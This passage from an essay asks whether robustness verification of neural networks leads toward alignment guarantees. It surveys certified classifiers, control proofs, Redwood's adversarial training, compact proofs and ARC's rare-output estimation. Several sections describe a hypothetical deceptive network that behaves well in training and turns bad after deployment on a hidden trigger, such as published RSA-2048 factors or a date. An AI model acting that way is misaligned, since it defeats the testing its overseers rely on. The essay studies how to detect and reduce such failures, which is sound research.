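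Cullen and colleagues accept that the objection has a limit. If the operator knows that no attacker can move an image by more than ε, and the certified radius is at least ε, then the original image would have received the same label. This protects against tampering, although the label may still be wrong. But the bound on the attacker is an assumption that the verifier can't check.

How the attacker measures distance also matters. For an image with 3,072 values, a straight-line radius of 1 guarantees safety against changes to every value only up to 1/√3072, or about 4.6 brightness steps, so an attacker who changes every value by 5 steps is outside the certified region. Rotating or shifting a picture can take it even further outside while leaving it recognisable. Attackers who see the certificates can also use them to avoid searching where no attack exists.

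Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to neglect other defences, so that certificates amount to "security theater". They would withhold certificates from untrusted users and treat them as one input to a risk assessment that also includes other screening and human judgement. They ask researchers to report memory use and computing time in a comparable way, to test on more realistic data, and to explain what a radius means for each data set, since a radius of 2 might contain all the other genuine images or none of them. They also want certificates that cover several kinds of change at once, and certificates for systems other than classifiers. For software, they recommend following the example of OpenDP, an open project that checks both the code and the proofs behind tools for protecting personal data.

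They consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, and answer that complacency could outweigh the benefit. They support this mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, not with evidence about how operators of certified classifiers behave. The technical points don't depend on this prediction about complacency.

### Gradual extension or closed domains

Supporters of the stepping-stone view can read these results as steady progress towards behaviour. In 2017 researchers could use a verifier to show that a network would not give certain bad advice. By 2024 they could prove, for some situations, that following a network's advice would not lead to a near collision. The car example also accounts for sensor errors, and the dosing controller example accounts for differences between patients. Researchers often use robustness verifiers for these proofs too. *Bridging Control with Neural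 Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using the leading robustness verifier for control problems. Ladner and colleagues report that every set of problems in the main track of the 2026 competition was available in the newer, more expressive query language, although some tools still used the older version.

Sceptics point out that each of the control proofs began in a closed domain that people already understood. Aircraft engineers had a table of good advice and a proven envelope, and pharmacologists had equations for a drug in the blood. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025, found little real-world validation, and listed language models as a subject for future research. Dolcetti and colleagues say that properties are harder to identify and define for systems that generate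 content than for classifiers. On this reading, verification succeeds when researchers can take an existing specification from another science, and no such science exists for an assistant that talks to the public.

The record supports the first reading on methods and the second on specifications. The control proofs establish what a network's outputs will cause, at least within a model of the system it controls. Critics said a verifier could not establish this kind of property alone, and although robustness verifiers were essential to those proofs, the rest came from physics and pharmacology. For language models, researchers have had to use word lists, pattern rules and other neural networks to decide what counts as harm, and most of the strongest bounds so far show that a model is unsafe.

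## What alignment research has taken from verification

The proofs about controllers came mostly from research on cars, aircraft and medicine. If robustness verification is a stepping stone to alignment guarantees, alignment researchers should also have found a use for it. Several lines of alignment research are close enough to verification to test this. Each might have borrowed a technique, such as bound propagation, or only a goal, such as assurance about untested inputs. It might also just resemble verification because both study rare failures of neural networks.

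### Adversarial training against catastrophes

In 2019 Evan Hubinger, then doing research at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano, developed an idea from Christiano's 2018 essay into the plan mentioned earlier, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Ordinary adversarial training works only on failures that an adversary can trigger, and Hubinger was concerned with failures that depend on inputs the adversary cannot produce.

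His example used RSA-2048, a large number whose two prime factors nobody knew. A deceptive network could behave well until it received an input containing those factors. The network could check them with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to find them to write the input. Training would therefore never trigger the bad behaviour, although an input could trigger it after deployment if someone published the factors. A network could also use the date as its cue.

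The relaxed version lets the adversary describe a situation without producing it, for example "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates

risk ≈ P(an input fits the description) × P(unacceptable behaviour, if it fits).

If one input in 10,000 fits the description and the network would misbehave on half of those, the risk is one in 20,000 per input. The overseer has to estimate how often the network would misbehave on the inputs that fit, without running it on any of them.

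Good behaviour during training is weak evidence of good behaviour later, even if the network isn't deceptive. Suppose a network fails at random at a fixed but unknown rate, and every rate is equally likely at the start. After n steps without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next m steps is m/(n + m + 1). After a million such steps, the chance of a failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps and about 50% over the next million. Like the certificates based on sampled prompts, this calculation assumes that future inputs come from the same source as past ones.

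Hubinger's plan, like verification, aims to control the worst case and gives an imaginary adversary more freedom than a real one has. But it relies on an overseer's judgement rather than a calculated bound, and it uses no verification algorithms.

In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried ordinary adversarial training, using any new injury to a character in a story as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model took three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second network, the classifier, scored each continuation and rejected those that seemed to contain an injury. Contractors then wrote passages meant to fool the classifier, and could see its score as they edited. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased some of the examples, and another tool suggested words to substitute. Redwood trained the classifier on the failures and repeated the process.

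| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations of ordinary stories that passed the filter but contained an injury | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Average time for a contractor with tools to find a failure | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The improvement on ordinary stories was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the reliability came from a strict threshold that rejected more than half of all continuations. The filtering had little effect on quality, since readers preferred the unfiltered text only about 51% of the time.

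The attack times matter more for alignment. Before adversarial training, Redwood would have had to label about 30,000 random continuations, for roughly $10,000, to find one failure. A contractor with the tools could find one for about $8. A very low average failure rate therefore gave little protection against someone trying to cause a failure, and adversarial training only doubled the effort required. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, called the results "a little bit disappointing" in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022).

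Ziegler also said that academic work on robustness usually considers tiny changes to an image, whereas Redwood's attackers could write anything. The team chose a task with no formal definition of failure because Ziegler expected alignment researchers to face such tasks eventually. Without such a definition, a verifier had no formal property to prove. The experiment borrowed its technique from research on adversarial examples, but not from the part of the field that produces certificates.

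### Proofs based on how a network works

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network could shorten a formal proof about it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network has learned by examining its weights and internal values. The researchers trained 151 small transformers from different random seeds, each with one layer and one attention head, to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

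There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. A computer can check them all, but this takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The researchers looked for shorter calculations that would still prove a minimum accuracy, and measured a proof's length by the number of operations.

The transformers had learned a simple algorithm. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, then outputs whichever number has the most weight. In the sequence 40, 35, 20, 7, the 40 gets nearly 500 times the weight of the 35, so the transformer answers 40.

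One proof uses the fact that the attention head takes a weighted average. If a transformer is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on mixtures of them. To cover 40, 12, 7, 30, for example, the researchers only need to check sequences with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other value, such as 40, 12, 12, 30 and 40, 7, 7, 30. They called this proof "cubic" because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

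The "sub-cubic" proofs go further. They replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst about whatever the approximations leave out.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
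| Sub-cubic, with a cruder bound on one component | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Plain intervals failed on the earlier two-unit network because the bound let one input take two values at once. The mean+diff trick deals with this by grouping terms that depend on the same quantity before taking the minimum.

The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. Among sub-cubic proofs, the bound tended to be tighter for transformers whose attention was closer to the simple pattern the proof assumed, so a more accurate understanding led to a better proof. The method also worked on longer inputs. For sequences of 20 numbers, checking every case would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and proved that average accuracy was at least 88.4%.

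The main obstacle was the small errors left by the approximations. These errors followed no pattern the researchers could identify, so a proof had to assume that they combined in the worst possible way. For example, 1,000 errors of 0.01 add up to 10 if they all point in the same direction, but typically to about 0.3 if their directions are random. When the researchers approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof established nothing. They suspected that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

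The bounds are also far from an alignment guarantee. The cubic proof's 95.3% accuracy bound leaves about 790,000 of the four-number sequences unproved, although the transformers fail on only about 13,000. A gap that size may be acceptable when measuring accuracy, but not when ruling out a catastrophe. The specification was also very easy to write, since everyone agrees which of four numbers is largest.

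Gross and colleagues cited Reluplex and interval training. They distinguished their work from earlier proofs, which mostly concerned local robustness and were derived from a network's architecture without regard to what its weights had learned. They compared their method to interactive theorem proving, in which a person guides a computer through a proof. Their goal of a formal guarantee came from formal verification in general. Like robustness verification, their method uses worst-case bounds, but they did not run a robustness verifier.

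Later work has used compact proofs mainly to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two further papers on the method and recommends it because a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues had also described compact proofs as a measure of how well researchers understand a network, and said it was an open question whether the method would scale. Some of them later worked on the 2026 software proofs described earlier.

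### Heuristic explanations instead of proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the compact proofs project but does not expect proof to succeed for large networks. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton says ARC is trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. He calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal" but considers compact proofs a useful start towards alternatives.

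Hilton objects that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. Ruling out these interactions means proving that no hidden structure exists, which is often extremely hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although almost anyone would guess so.

A heuristic explanation starts from that kind of guess. It estimates a network's behaviour by assuming that its parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, so finding a new connection can change the estimate. ARC tried this on the transformers that pick the largest number, roughly following the cubic proof but approximating the errors instead of assuming the worst. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven minimums were.

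ARC also proposed a way to score explanations, called surprise accounting. The score is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once the explanation is known. Surprise is counted in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. Hilton's example is a circuit of logic gates that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs.

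| Explanation | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true three quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is also a proof, because either a statement or its opposite must be true. The OR-gate explanation is not one, but it removes more than half of the surprise. A heuristic explanation can therefore be useful before anyone fully understands a system.

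Heuristic explanations give up soundness. The approach assumes that structure, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, is absent until someone finds it.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Research update* compares a heuristic estimator, which takes a mathematical expression and arguments about its value, to a proof verifier, which takes a mathematical statement and a proposed proof. ARC has thus kept verification's goal of drawing conclusions from a network's structure, but deliberately rejected its standard of evidence.

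### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Such estimates can show how often a network will do something too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random text, including Python code and Spanish words. For each kind, they chose 256 word fragments that the model would produce with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

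Importance sampling oversamples inputs that cause the rare output, then gives them less weight to compensate. Suppose an input normally appears once in a million draws, and the method raises this to once in ten. Each appearance then counts as only 1/100,000 of an ordinary one, so the estimate is still correct on average.

Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare output without having to find an input that produces it. The best version records the network's internal values on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns n records into n² combinations, some of which may produce the rare output. The method assumes the two parts are independent.

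Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. Wu and Hilton still considered extrapolation more promising. Importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the failure, such as one containing the factors of RSA-2048. Training a network to reduce an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to adversarial training, since it uses the failures the search has found. Training against an extrapolated estimate might reduce failures that no search can find.

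The experiment was still very different from a realistic catastrophe. Its inputs were independently chosen word fragments, and the "behaviour" was a single fragment that a developer could simply block.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models and probabilities. They pointed out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs, while extrapolation tended to overestimate.

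Their own method uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in a billion, for example, is nine successive chances of one in ten. The program starts with a population of typical internal states, keeps those closest to producing the rare output, makes varied copies of them and repeats. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting was the most accurate method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal to extrapolation on the two-layer model. Extrapolation did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate, which a safety team might reasonably prefer. Neither method gives a certificate, since both rely on assumptions about the internal states that may be wrong.

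Parulekar and Liu also describe 2026 work by Angell and colleagues, who estimate how often a model gives a complete harmful reply to one fixed prompt. A complete harmful reply is closer to the failures people worry about than a single word fragment is.

This line of research contains the clearest case of a borrowed technique, multilevel splitting. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb et al., 2018), which cites many works on neural network verification, had already applied it to image classifiers. Wu and Hilton credit Webb and colleagues with studying the problem earlier, and Parulekar and Liu adapted Webb and colleagues' approach to language models. However, multilevel splitting came from statistical physics and particle simulation, and Webb and colleagues thank another researcher for suggesting that they try it on robustness.

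### Beating random sampling

After these experiments, ARC moved to theoretical work on simpler networks, as Hilton explains in the talk *Low probability estimation*. In 2025 it set itself a general target, the "matching sampling principle". This is the conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate something about a network, a "mechanistic" method can do at least as well with the same amount of computation. A mechanistic method reasons from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

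*Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the possible benefit. In its example, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of catastrophe is 10^−18. Sampling would need about 10^18 tries to find one case, but estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million. ARC hopes to train networks to lower such estimates, so that training can reduce a danger that has never appeared in a test.

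*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieved part of this for simple networks with random, untrained weights. Its method describes the inputs with statistics such as averages and correlations, then calculates how each layer changes them. In networks of width 256, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

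The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%. That many samples would almost always contain no such event.

ARC's method merely resembles bound propagation. Both work through a network layer by layer, but they calculate different things. If a ReLU's input follows a standard bell curve, its average output is about 0.40, the kind of figure ARC's method tracks. A verifier given the input range −3 to 3 would report only that the output lies between 0 and 3. Wu and colleagues trace their formulas to earlier work on uncertain inputs, going back to a 1999 paper by Frey and Hinton, and do not mention robustness verification in their account of related work.

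The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since extended its methods to other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* includes random versions of 3-SAT, the problem used to prove that verification is NP-complete. ARC also runs a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

Trained networks are much harder to analyse than random ones, because training adds structure that the random-network methods don't account for. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to record this structure as it forms during training, partly because someone could deliberately scramble a finished network's weights so that no practical analysis would reveal how it works. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding and using such structure. ARC has also spent very little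 time on realistic inputs or on deciding which behaviour to reward. Like the verifiers, ARC's method still needs someone to supply a specification.

### Whether this work needed robustness verification

Most of this research could probably have happened without robustness verification. None of the projects ran a robustness verifier, and the researchers name other sources for nearly every technique. Gross and colleagues drew on theorem proving and interpretability, and multilevel splitting came from physics. Redwood and Hubinger relied on adversarial training, which grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples in 2013. Robustness verification for image classifiers grew out of the same discovery, so it seems to share an origin with these projects rather than to have led to them.

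The best argument that verification influenced alignment research is based on Christiano's work. He discussed verification in 2018, guided Hubinger's work in 2019, gave the compact proofs project its initial support and co-wrote ARC's 2026 paper on random networks. Verification may have shaped how he thought about worst-case behaviour, but he could have become concerned about irreversible failures without any work on image classifiers.

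ARC seems to have given up on proof largely independently of robustness research, though that research could have shown alignment researchers what to avoid. Robustness researchers had spent years dealing with worst-case errors that grow from layer to layer, and ARC gave up on proof for much the same reason. However, Hilton illustrates the problem with compact proofs rather than robustness verifiers. Christiano and two colleagues had also proposed heuristic arguments in 2022, before the compact proofs paper appeared.

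Citations are an imperfect guide to what alignment research has taken from verification, because people also carry ideas between fields. Christian Szegedy, who led the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, also co-authored the 2024 framework for guaranteed safe AI. A citation can show that researchers knew about earlier work, but not that they needed it. None of these authors discusses what they would have done without robustness verification.

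Supporters of the stepping-stone view can answer that it is too early to expect alignment research to have borrowed much from verification, because alignment researchers have rarely had a specification to give a verifier. If they learn to write useful specifications, or to identify the internal value that shows when a network believes its advice is harmful, they may start using verifiers. That is possible, but the usefulness of robustness verification would then depend on progress that its own methods have not supplied.
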